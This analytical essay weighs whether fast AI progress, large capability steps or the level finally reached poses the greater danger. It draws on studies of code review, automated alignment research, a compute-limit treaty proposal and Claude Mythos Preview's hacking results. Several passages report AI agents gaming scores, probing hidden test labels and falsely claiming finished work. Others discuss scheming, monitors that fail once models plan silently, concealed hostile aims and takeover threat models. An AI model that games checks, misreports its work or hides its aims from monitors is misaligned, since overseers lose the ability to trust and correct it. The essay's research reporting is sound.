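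No company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues found evidence that review is becoming less thorough in open-source AI projects run by 224 organizations on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. People still reviewed about 80% of the proposed changes that showed no sign of AI use, but their comments per line fell to 46% of the early-2024 level for those changes and 36% for changes with detected AI use.

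The amount of code nearly tripled while review comments per line fell to somewhat under half, which suggests that the total number of comments stayed roughly the same or rose slightly. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different sets of contributors. We would expect this result if reviewers had a nearly fixed amount of attention and spread it over more code, but it might also mean that the code got cleaner or that AI tools caught problems before a person looked. Volunteers and companies working in public may also behave differently from staff at a leading laboratory.

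The closest evidence on the audits themselves is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's. They concede that if the auditors found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit had failed to detect that they didn't. Auditors could partly solve this by also examining stand-ins who had only crammed for the meeting, to see whether they pass.

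Money and competition will probably be harder problems than the test itself. Auditors who depend on a company for fees or access have reason to be lenient, and a company racing its competitors has reason to weaken the standard. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want governments to eventually require audits by outsiders the company doesn't choose.

### Is the harm from speed or from delegation?

If the managers of the team with 100 changes a week decide that the agents can be trusted and cut review time to 12.5 hours, the staff will read one change in eight, even though the team's output has not risen. That is the same share as in the top row of the table.

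The slow team may also get worse at oversight over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation turns workers into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." Randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, support this conclusion. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly more efficient. These developers were learning something unfamiliar, though, and a researcher with ten years' experience may lose less.

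A fast laboratory can keep understanding its research if it accepts the speedups in the last column of the table or hires more reviewers. It also has a commercial reason to do so. Anthropic analyzed how people use its coding agent and found that the agent does more good work for workers who bring more understanding. But experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge, so the commercial reason is to maintain basic competence, and probably not the thorough understanding that an auditor would ask for.

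The GitHub data suggest that speed plays a larger role. Reviewers left half as many comments per line even on changes with no detected AI use, which people had apparently written themselves. Reviewers seem to have paid less attention to everything because they had more to read. However, agents may have written much of the supposedly human code, since Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in 17% of changes by the end and call that figure a minimum.

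Delegation looks like the more direct cause, and speed makes it harder to resist. At the old pace, the team in the example could review everything without losing output. Once agents can make 800 changes a week and half of them need close review, insisting on those reviews means giving up 600 changes a week. A company with competitors will be tempted to decide that fewer changes need review. That is still the company's decision, and a regulator could require the reviews without limiting the pace directly, though progress would slow to what the reviewers could handle. Speed also does harm of its own where extra staff can't help. Ten reviewers can read ten changes at once, but somebody also has to understand how hundreds of changes fit together, and dividing that work among more people doesn't make it much faster.

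An experiment could test whether speed or delegation to AI agents reduces teams' understanding of their own work. A company would limit how many changes some teams can merge each week, while leaving agents the same share of the work. A second group would keep its pace, but people would make the design decisions themselves. A third group would change nothing. After a few months, auditors would assess how well each group understood its work. Speed was a cause if the first group did better than the third, and delegation was a cause if the second group did. Without an experiment, researchers could compare teams with similar output per reviewer but different ratings on Epoch AI's scale.

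To oversee such research, people would need data that companies don't publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both report how often staff step in to correct agents, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither reports whether the staff understand the results. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, finds that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on the patchy information that companies choose to release.

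A pause in development could also help show why people had fallen behind. If they simply had too much to read, their understanding should recover once they had time to catch up. If they had lost the skill to follow the work, extra time would help much less, and so would a limit on the pace of progress.

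## Can safety work speed up as fast as capabilities?

The best reply to the speed thesis is that AI can speed up safety work too. If agents help researchers find and fix a model's faults as much as they help build the next model, people may be no worse off at four times the old pace. On this view, a high rate of progress is dangerous only when capabilities outrun *alignment* (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and the testing and monitoring that go with it.

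*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes two ways to stay safe. Either the "safety range", roughly the capabilities that people can handle safely, expands fast enough, or developers hold back the frontier until it does. The speaker worries about a world in which huge numbers of AI workers push capabilities forward while safety still depends on human labor.

### The ratio

An old-pace month of safety work is what safety researchers got done in a month before AI helped them much. Suppose each old-pace month of capability progress requires one old-pace month of safety work, and that safety researchers were just keeping up. The table shows what happens as capabilities advance by 12 old-pace months.

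| Speed of capabilities | Speed of safety work | Ratio of safety to capabilities | Time for capabilities to advance | Safety work done by then | Further wait for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1 times | 1 | 12 months | 12 of 12 | none |
| 4 times | 4 times | 1 | 3 months | 12 of 12 | none |
| 4 times | 2 times | 0.5 | 3 months | 6 of 12 | 3 months |
| 4 times | 1 times | 0.25 | 3 months | 3 of 12 | 9 months |
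| 2 times | 2 times | 1 | 6 months | 12 of 12 | none |

If safety work and capabilities research both run four times as fast, the balance between them is unchanged. If safety work runs only twice as fast, half of it is still undone when the new capabilities arrive. Holding capabilities research to twice its old pace would restore the balance, and so would doubling the speed of safety work again.

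The argument assumes that safety work was keeping up before the speedup. If people were doing only half the necessary safety work, speeding everything up fourfold would still leave half of it undone, and the backlog would grow four times as fast.

A small amount of slow work can also hold back the rest. If a fraction *f* of safety work can't go any faster and AI speeds up the remainder *k*-fold, then by Amdahl's law

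safety speedup = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

If a third of safety work stays at its old pace and the rest runs four times as fast, safety work as a whole runs twice as fast. Even if agents did the rest instantly, safety work would only triple in speed. Capabilities research also has slow parts, so whether safety keeps up depends on which side has more of them.

### Agents as alignment researchers

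The most direct evidence that AI can speed up safety work is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

The teacher and student were small open models, and the student was roughly eight times the teacher's size. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using only the teacher's error-prone labels. Its score was the share of the performance gap it closed, where 0 meant doing no better than the teacher and 1 meant doing as well as a student trained on the correct answers.

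Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. They proposed ideas, ran their own experiments and posted results to a shared forum. People chose the problem, wrote the scoring rule and gave each agent a vague starting direction. When the researchers left out the starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less, though still almost three times as much as the two researchers had.

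That does not show the agents were four times as fast, because nobody knows how long the two researchers would have needed to reach 97%, or whether they could have reached it with the methods they were tuning. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), also calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success.

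The agents' best method carried over to other subjects, recovering 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. Their second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. The researchers then took a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system, where it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They tried only one idea and suspect they set it up badly, so the failure isn't conclusive. But they also found that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, so people may spend much longer making a method useful than agents spend finding it.

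The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Agents worked out hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified the cheating entries they detected. They expect the main difficulty to shift from coming up with ideas to designing tests that agents can't game.

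A follow-up in August was closer to what companies do with real products. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known faults, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, checked the benchmark scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

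Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

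In the test most relevant to the relative-pace argument, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had raised that model's score on an automated audit of its behavior to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after full alignment training, scored 72%. A weaker model therefore did much of the measurable work of aligning a stronger one in under three days. Both scores cover only the ten faults on the list, so they are weak evidence about faults that nobody had thought to measure.

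### Automated code review

AI can also help with more ordinary work, such as catching bugs. In a retrospective test, Anthropic looked at bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai and found that about one in three would never have reached users if Claude had reviewed every code change. The very good engineers who wrote that code had missed those bugs.

Whether catching a third of serious bugs is enough depends on how much code engineers merge. If they merge eight times as many changes, and each is as likely as before to contain a serious bug, a reviewer that catches a third of those bugs still lets through 5.3 times as many as before. To hold the number steady, it would have to catch seven in eight. If Claude writes cleaner code than people do, the target is lower. The test also covered only bugs that had caused visible trouble. A flaw in how a model learns its goals might cause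 none until much later, so nobody could include it in a retrospective test.

### Which safety tasks can people check?

In both of Anthropic's alignment experiments the agents had a score to aim at. Much of alignment research has none. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sort research tasks by how well people can judge the results:

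| Kind of task | Examples | How well people can judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Proving a theorem, writing code for an experiment | Well, because experts agree on what counts as success |
| Fuzzy but easy to supervise | Writing, spotting a bus in a photograph | Well, even if they can't specify why an answer is right |
| Fuzzy and hard to supervise | Deciding what an honesty test implies about a future model, combining evidence into one estimate of risk, choosing research directions | Badly, because their judgment has systematic flaws |

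Capabilities researchers mostly get quick, clear feedback. They train a model, measure it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but they can't safely test this directly. They use substitutes, such as tests on weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can conclude from the results. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". For example, people can't safely check a plan for controlling superintelligence by building one.

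Bowkis and colleagues argue that handing these tasks to AI agents could make errors harder to spot, even if no agent attempts sabotage. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. In one of their examples, an agent testing whether a model is *scheming* (pursuing a hidden goal) names the file "scheming_test.py", which could tip off the model.

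They also worry about combining evidence. Suppose researchers initially think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and agents produce ten papers, each of which doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, those odds rise to 2^10 to 1, and the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide no evidence, and the chance is still 50%. Even if the theory is sound, the papers may count as only one piece of evidence, which leaves the chance at 33%. Copies of one model share their training and many of their assumptions, so ten papers from them may provide far less evidence than ten papers from ten laboratories, however quickly the copies produce them.

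There are already reasons to doubt agents' reports about their own work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In the August study, where success was possible and a monitor read every method's code, Chen and colleagues found cheating in only 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was just resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

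If agents took over the whole job, nobody would be left to catch such failures. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) calls full automation of alignment research "a contradiction in terms", because building the final automated researcher would be the last alignment work that people do. If people got that system wrong, they could not count on its research to correct the mistake.

Capabilities research also has fuzzy tasks, which narrows the difference between it and safety research. Two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gave preliminary evidence that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research on their own. As agents get better at the judgment such work requires, both kinds of research should benefit. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* urges caution about building these skills for safety research, because they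 would probably speed up AI research in general and leave less time for plans that need it.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* is the only forecast covered here that directly compares speedups in safety and capabilities research. It predicts that most areas of capabilities research will reach a tenfold speedup before safety research does. Its author spent about a week on the question and asks readers to treat the conclusion as tentative. Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams, and they urge companies to collect it. Until they do, nobody can say which row of the first table describes the industry.

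### Work that takes calendar time

Some safety work would stay slow even if everyone could agree on the answers. The agents in the August study could try so many ideas because each idea took only half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect that harder faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. They therefore think alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities as models advance.

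Sonnet 5 made its roughly 50 attempts in 60 hours. If each attempt had taken three days to test, 50 in a row would have taken 150 days. Running five at a time would cut that to 30 days, if the company had enough computing power, but the agent would then have only ten chances to learn from earlier results.

Public decisions are even harder to speed up. Anthropic observes that greater intelligence can't make an election happen sooner or reveal what a drug does over decades of use. AI tools could help officials forecast and draft, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that rapid progress might push governments into reforms. But people who have to live with a decision about AI also need time to hear about it, argue over it and change their minds, and having an AI system do this for them would defeat the purpose of asking them.

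### One or two years, or many?

Amodei believes that if companies gained even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent them on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. They would use the time to improve training methods and to work on testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The public would also have longer to deliberate. He argued in September 2026 that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying them to reduce alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that the right choices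 can make AI's risks "very small".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group does not think people are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. The scenario it recommends in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of the length, with governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

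Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about the goal. Amodei's one or two years are meant to reduce the risk greatly, while Lifland wants high confidence about systems far beyond today's. Both could be right. But when Amodei says the risks can become very small, he is promising something close to Lifland's standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

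They may also differ about how far AI can speed up safety work. If aligning superintelligence takes 20 years of research at the old pace, it would take two years with a tenfold speedup from AI and ten years with a twofold speedup. Lifland says his group has already allowed for AI's help, so he must expect the speedup to be modest, the remaining problem to be very large, or both.

Amodei's bacteria analogy raises a problem for his own proposal. If researchers could learn too little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they may also learn too little about superintelligence by studying the models of 2026. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that researchers can test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people, and that the methods may stop working on stronger ones. It might therefore be better to spread the extra time over several generations of models than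 to spend it all on the current one. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, also argues that people need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which much depends on how productive safety research is. A company needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, and it has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI along the way. A regulator caps the danger in any one month, and competition from a rival limits the total delay to 12 months, so the company has at most 30 months. To stay under the cap, it must learn enough to halve the danger of its final model nearly six times. With all its computing power on safety, each halving takes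 2.9 months, so the learning takes about 17 of the 30 months.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can satisfy both the cap and the deadline. If its productivity is moderately above that minimum, the company can do a long stretch of safety research first and then develop its models at the usual pace, which cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Compared with going at full speed from the start, this delays each milestone by the length of that first stretch. But the company's computing power keeps growing during the delay, so it can then develop its models at the usual pace with a smaller share of that power and put more into safety research.

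Gan took the scenario's figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so the model can't settle whether Amodei or Lifland is right. But it shows that a delay helps little unless companies change what they do with it. At full speed, the company in Gan's model puts 5% of its computing power into safety research. If it paused and gave all its computing power to customers, it would learn nothing new about safety, however long the pause lasted, and the AI models already in use would still pose a danger every month.

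## When is a large step, or the level reached, the greater danger?

The size thesis holds that the danger lies in large steps between tested models or in how capable AI finally becomes. If that is right, slow progress can also end badly.

### Safeguards built for the previous model

A company can test its safeguards only on models it already has, so it can't know before training a more capable model whether they will still work. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning is useful only while the agent can't plan much without writing its plans down. At some level of capability, the agent will no longer need to write them down, and nobody knows that level in advance.

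Suppose that safeguards fail independently of one another, on average once for every 12 old-pace months of added capability. Suppose also that testers find every failure in each new model and the company repairs it before training the next. For a step of *s* old-pace months,

chance of at least one failure = 1 − e^(−*s*/12)

chance of two or more failures at once = 1 − (1 + *s*/12) × e^(−*s*/12)

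The table applies this to a total gain of 24 old-pace months. The failure rate is invented.

| Steps | Chance that a given step causes a failure | Chance that a given step causes two or more | Chance that some step causes two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps of 3 | 22% | 3% | 19% |
| 2 steps of 12 | 63% | 26% | 46% |
| 1 step of 24 | 86% | 59% | 59% |

Every row averages two failures. With smaller steps, failures are less likely to occur in the same step, which matters because one safeguard can make up for the failure of another. For example, if training leaves a model with a bad habit, a working monitor may still catch it. Smaller steps also let testers find a failure sooner. On average, the model is half a step past the point of failure when they examine it, which is 1.5 old-pace months in the top row and 12 in the bottom one.

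These formulas don't include calendar time, so spreading the single leap over ten years would leave its 59% unchanged. This is the best argument against the speed thesis. But the assumption that the company repairs each failure before training the next model does depend on calendar time, because repairs take weeks or months.

Developers may also need each model to help align the next one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy without fully endorsing it, gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. On this reasoning, continuous progress is safer even if takeoff is fairly fast. Anthropic's August experiment with Sonnet 5 fits the argument, but the model that Sonnet 5 helped align was only slightly more capable, so the result is weak evidence about wider gaps.

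### Will there be models in between?

Whether developers can take small steps depends partly on the technology. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks many disagreements in the field stem from this question. In *Continuity Assumptions* he compares two cliffs. One is a step function, which jumps from a low value to a high one. The other is a very steep curve, which looks the same from a distance but passes through every value in between.

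On the steep curve, some AI systems would try to deceive people and do it badly. A developer that tested for deception throughout training would catch one of these, study it and try remedies. Seeing its clumsy lies might also convince people who had dismissed the danger that it is real. With a true jump, the developer would go straight from a model that can't deceive anyone to one whose deception nobody can detect.

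Yudkowsky expects jumps partly because of his comparison of humans with chimpanzees. Christiano replies that evolution was selecting for reproduction and favored intelligence only when it happened to help, so abilities could rise quickly once selection began to favor intelligence directly. AI companies, by contrast, have spent years and a great deal of money improving capability directly. So before anyone builds a system that is excellent at AI research, somebody will probably have built a mediocre one and found it profitable. Yudkowsky has less faith in the market and thinks one project could find something important that everybody else has missed.

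There is some historical evidence for both men's views. The research group AI Impacts looked at 38 technological trends and found 10 events that put a trend far ahead of schedule. But it chose trends that were likely to contain jumps, so those numbers don't show how common jumps usually are. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate that and got 24%. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued for a figure as low as 5% for AI around human level. He said nuclear weapons made a jump because they relied on entirely new physics, and he saw nothing comparable in AI.

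Progress that is sudden in calendar time may also be gradual by another measure. Kulveit points out that the rise of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, looks much less sudden when plotted against the effort put into learning. A model that seems to appear suddenly has usually passed through weaker versions during training. Its developer can save and test those versions, which makes the steps smaller without slowing progress.

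That works only if training takes long enough. One reader of Kulveit's essay imagined a new algorithm that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. The rise is continuous by Kulveit's definition, but nobody would have time to study the systems in between. Kulveit answered that the developer would control the training and could stop it near human level if monitoring was fast enough. Another reader doubted this, because a misaligned system might pretend to be stuck at human level while it kept improving. A third reader thought continuity makes no practical difference once change is too fast for people to notice and react.

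This last point partly supports the speed thesis, because an intermediate model is useful only if somebody has time to examine it and act on what they find before a better one replaces it.

### One attempt at the critical level

Yudkowsky's argument no longer depends on a fast takeoff. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Its premise is that at some level of capability, an AI system could take control of the world and keep it. People can survive a failed attempt to align a system below that level and learn from it, but they could not recover from a failure at that level. Alignment methods would therefore have to work on the first critical attempt, and all the evidence for them would come from weaker systems.

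This argument assumes nothing about the rate of progress. Slower progress gives researchers more practice, but always on systems that couldn't have won against humans. Even a tiny gain could matter. A reader of *Continuity Assumptions* argued that today's model may have a way to kill everyone that yesterday's lacked, and that a safe test can't give a model such an option. The model would first have that option in the real world.

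If safeguards fail evenly as capability rises, small steps still help at the critical level. In the failure table, a small step that crosses it has a 22% chance of causing a failure, compared with 86% for a large one. The argument that the level reached is the greater danger assumes that failures cluster around that threshold. They might, because a system with hostile aims has reason to hide them until it is capable enough to win. In that case, crossing the threshold is very dangerous however small the step.

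Some critics deny that there will be a critical attempt. They expect many AI systems to gradually take over more of the economy and government, with no single system able to seize everything. People would correct faults along the way, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, misbehaved in 2023. Kulveit similarly hopes for a path on which no single AI is ever able to kill everyone.

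That path requires good defenses against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, nuclear blackmail and much else, and weaknesses in two or three of them could be enough for it to fail. Kulveit also doubts that gradual change is safe in itself. He imagines a world where people align each human-level system almost perfectly and still end up powerless, with no idea what is going on. Correcting faults along the way also takes time. If the critics are right that there is no critical level, the rate of progress matters more.

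### A proposal to stop below the danger

If the danger depends on the level reached, the obvious remedy is to stay below the dangerous level. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to do this. All four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

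The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would already rule out a training run the size of the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models. Governments would locate AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site.

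Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10^24 operations could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months (log 4 / log 3 = 1.26 years). Some advances are also sudden and could come with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

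Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until models look more dangerous. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce the dangerous one, they say, so the limit has to leave a wide margin. Once such a model exists, governments would have to police its use as well as ban training. Under their proposal, the halt might last decades and would end only when conditions had changed, for example when alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years.

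They acknowledge serious drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse the new surveillance powers. There is no political will for the agreement yet. A country that broke it might build superintelligence quickly, because the chips would still exist. The limit is also only a rough measure of capability, and a long halt might lead to a jump in capability later.

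Scher and colleagues want to stop early partly because AI capable of automating AI research might produce superhuman systems within months or a few years. But their remedy would be much the same if it took thirty years, because they don't think anyone knows how to align such systems.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, on April 7, 2026, and did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the model a larger jump in capabilities than most earlier releases.

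Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into one index, on which its best models had been gaining roughly 15 points a year. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, estimates from Anthropic's chart that a newer model gained about 8 points over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about six months.

Anthropic estimates that the trend became 1.86 to 4.3 times steeper, depending on where the new trend is taken to begin. Starting from Opus 4.5 gives the low figure. Starting from Opus 4.6 gives the high one, which rests on two models released two months apart and is the source of the "eight months" in the analysis's title. If Anthropic had waited until June to announce the same model, the rate would have been half as high, but the step would have been just as large.

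The jump also didn't continue in the next model. Nine days later Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 for Mythos Preview. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead.

Anthropic credits the gains to human research. The staff it interviewed said that AI had not helped them significantly, but Anthropic won't publish the details. Model size may also have contributed. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after allowing for the larger model and the time elapsed, though he thinks the renewed ability to build larger models is itself a break. Under either explanation, a rule that limited only AI-run research would probably not have covered this jump.

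#### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Mythos Preview's hacking skills caused the most alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model as good at exploiting flaws would have arrived around November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

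It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. Among 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws made public rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic publicized.

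The curl project is a harder test because several AI scanners had already checked its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, which still saves people a lot of work.

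#### A smooth gain can look like a leap

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In one test, models attempt a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. But Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

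The average suggests a moderate gain and the completed attacks suggest a new kind of threat. Both can come from the same smooth improvement. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attack, it finishes all 32 steps with probability *p*^32. Raising *p* from 90% to 96% lifts the chance of finishing from 3% to 27%. The steps in a real attack differ in difficulty and the model can often try again, so this is only a sketch. It does show how a dangerous capability could appear suddenly without a jump in the underlying skill. (AISI's networks had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.)

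*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, likewise treats Mythos as one point on an accelerating path. Models were already skilled at hacking in 2025, and Opus 4.6 was itself a notable jump.

#### What the step did to the tests

The best support Mythos Preview gives the step-size argument is its effect on Anthropic's tests. The model solved every challenge the company tried from Cybench, a standard set of hacking problems, and reached the ceiling of many other tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on staff impressions and on trends it calls highly noisy. The company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Small steps would eventually have reached the same ceilings, but they would have given people a chance to build harder tests first.

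This case is also evidence that the danger depends on the level reached. The model was Anthropic's best-aligned so far by essentially every measure the company had, but Anthropic still put the risk from misalignment higher than for earlier models, though very low, because a more capable system can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Anthropic added that its current methods could easily be inadequate for significantly more advanced systems. Reaching those systems slowly would help with this only if people used the time to improve the methods.

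### Who saw the jump

Different people saw steps of different sizes. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model widely on February 24, after a 24-hour review to check that it wouldn't damage the company's systems. Some outside evaluations also used an early version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 in those tests. People who read the results reasonably asked why the model was getting so much attention. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger.

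AISI's first report found that Mythos Preview couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Epoch AI notes that the April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, when no other model had ever done so. Tests that were too easy also obscured differences between models, because two models that both score near the maximum look equal even if one is far better. Newer, harder tests then revealed the gap.

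Most people couldn't use any version, and the Anthropic models they could use, including Opus 4.7, stayed near the old trend. If a company uses its unreleased models to build their successors, several generations could pass before anyone outside the company examines one, and outsiders would then see all the gains in a single step.

One reason to deploy a powerful model, according to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, is that withholding it may only mean a rival releases something similar later, to a public with no experience of anything like it. But a company that releases a dangerous model to keep the steps in capability small exposes people to the danger it wants them to learn about. Anthropic's limited release was a compromise. It gave firms that maintain important software early access to the new capabilities, while everyone else had to rely on published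 test results.

Rival companies can also make the steps smaller. GPT-5.5 was a public model that fell between the old trend and the April version of Mythos Preview, and its launch did not set off a wave of catastrophic attacks. That is mildly reassuring about a step of that size, but it is not evidence about what would happen if the leading company were several years ahead.

### Small and large steps at slow and fast rates

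The step equals the rate of progress multiplied by the interval between tests, so a developer can combine a small or large step with either rate by changing the interval. The table below again assumes one safeguard failure for every 12 months of capability progress at the old pace. It also assumes that each repair takes one team six months, so the team can repair two failures a year. One failure appears each year at the old pace, and four appear each year at four times that pace.

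The table applies to models below the critical level, where people survive a failure and can repair it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a misaligned system above that level is fatal in every case the table lists.

| Step size | Rate | Example | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Slow | 3 old-pace months of capability every 3 months | Testing and repair both keep up. People may still drift past a dangerous level because no single model alarms them. |
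| Small | Fast | 3 old-pace months every 3 weeks | Repair fails. Each test is a good guide to the next model, but half the failures found each year are still there at the end of it. |
| Large | Slow | 24 old-pace months every 24 months | Prediction fails. Several safeguards may break at once in a model unlike any that people have tested. They have time to repair them, but only after the model exists. |
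| Large | Fast | 24 old-pace months every 6 months | Prediction and repair both fail. Safeguards break together, and the next leap comes before the team has finished mending them. |

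## Will AI-driven research keep accelerating or run into limits?

Most of the examples so far fixed the rate of progress in advance. When AI improves AI, the rate depends on how each improvement affects the next. Each one makes AI researchers more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. If the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty, progress speeds up even when nobody adds people or chips; if it doesn't, progress slows unless companies keep adding them.

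### Growth equations

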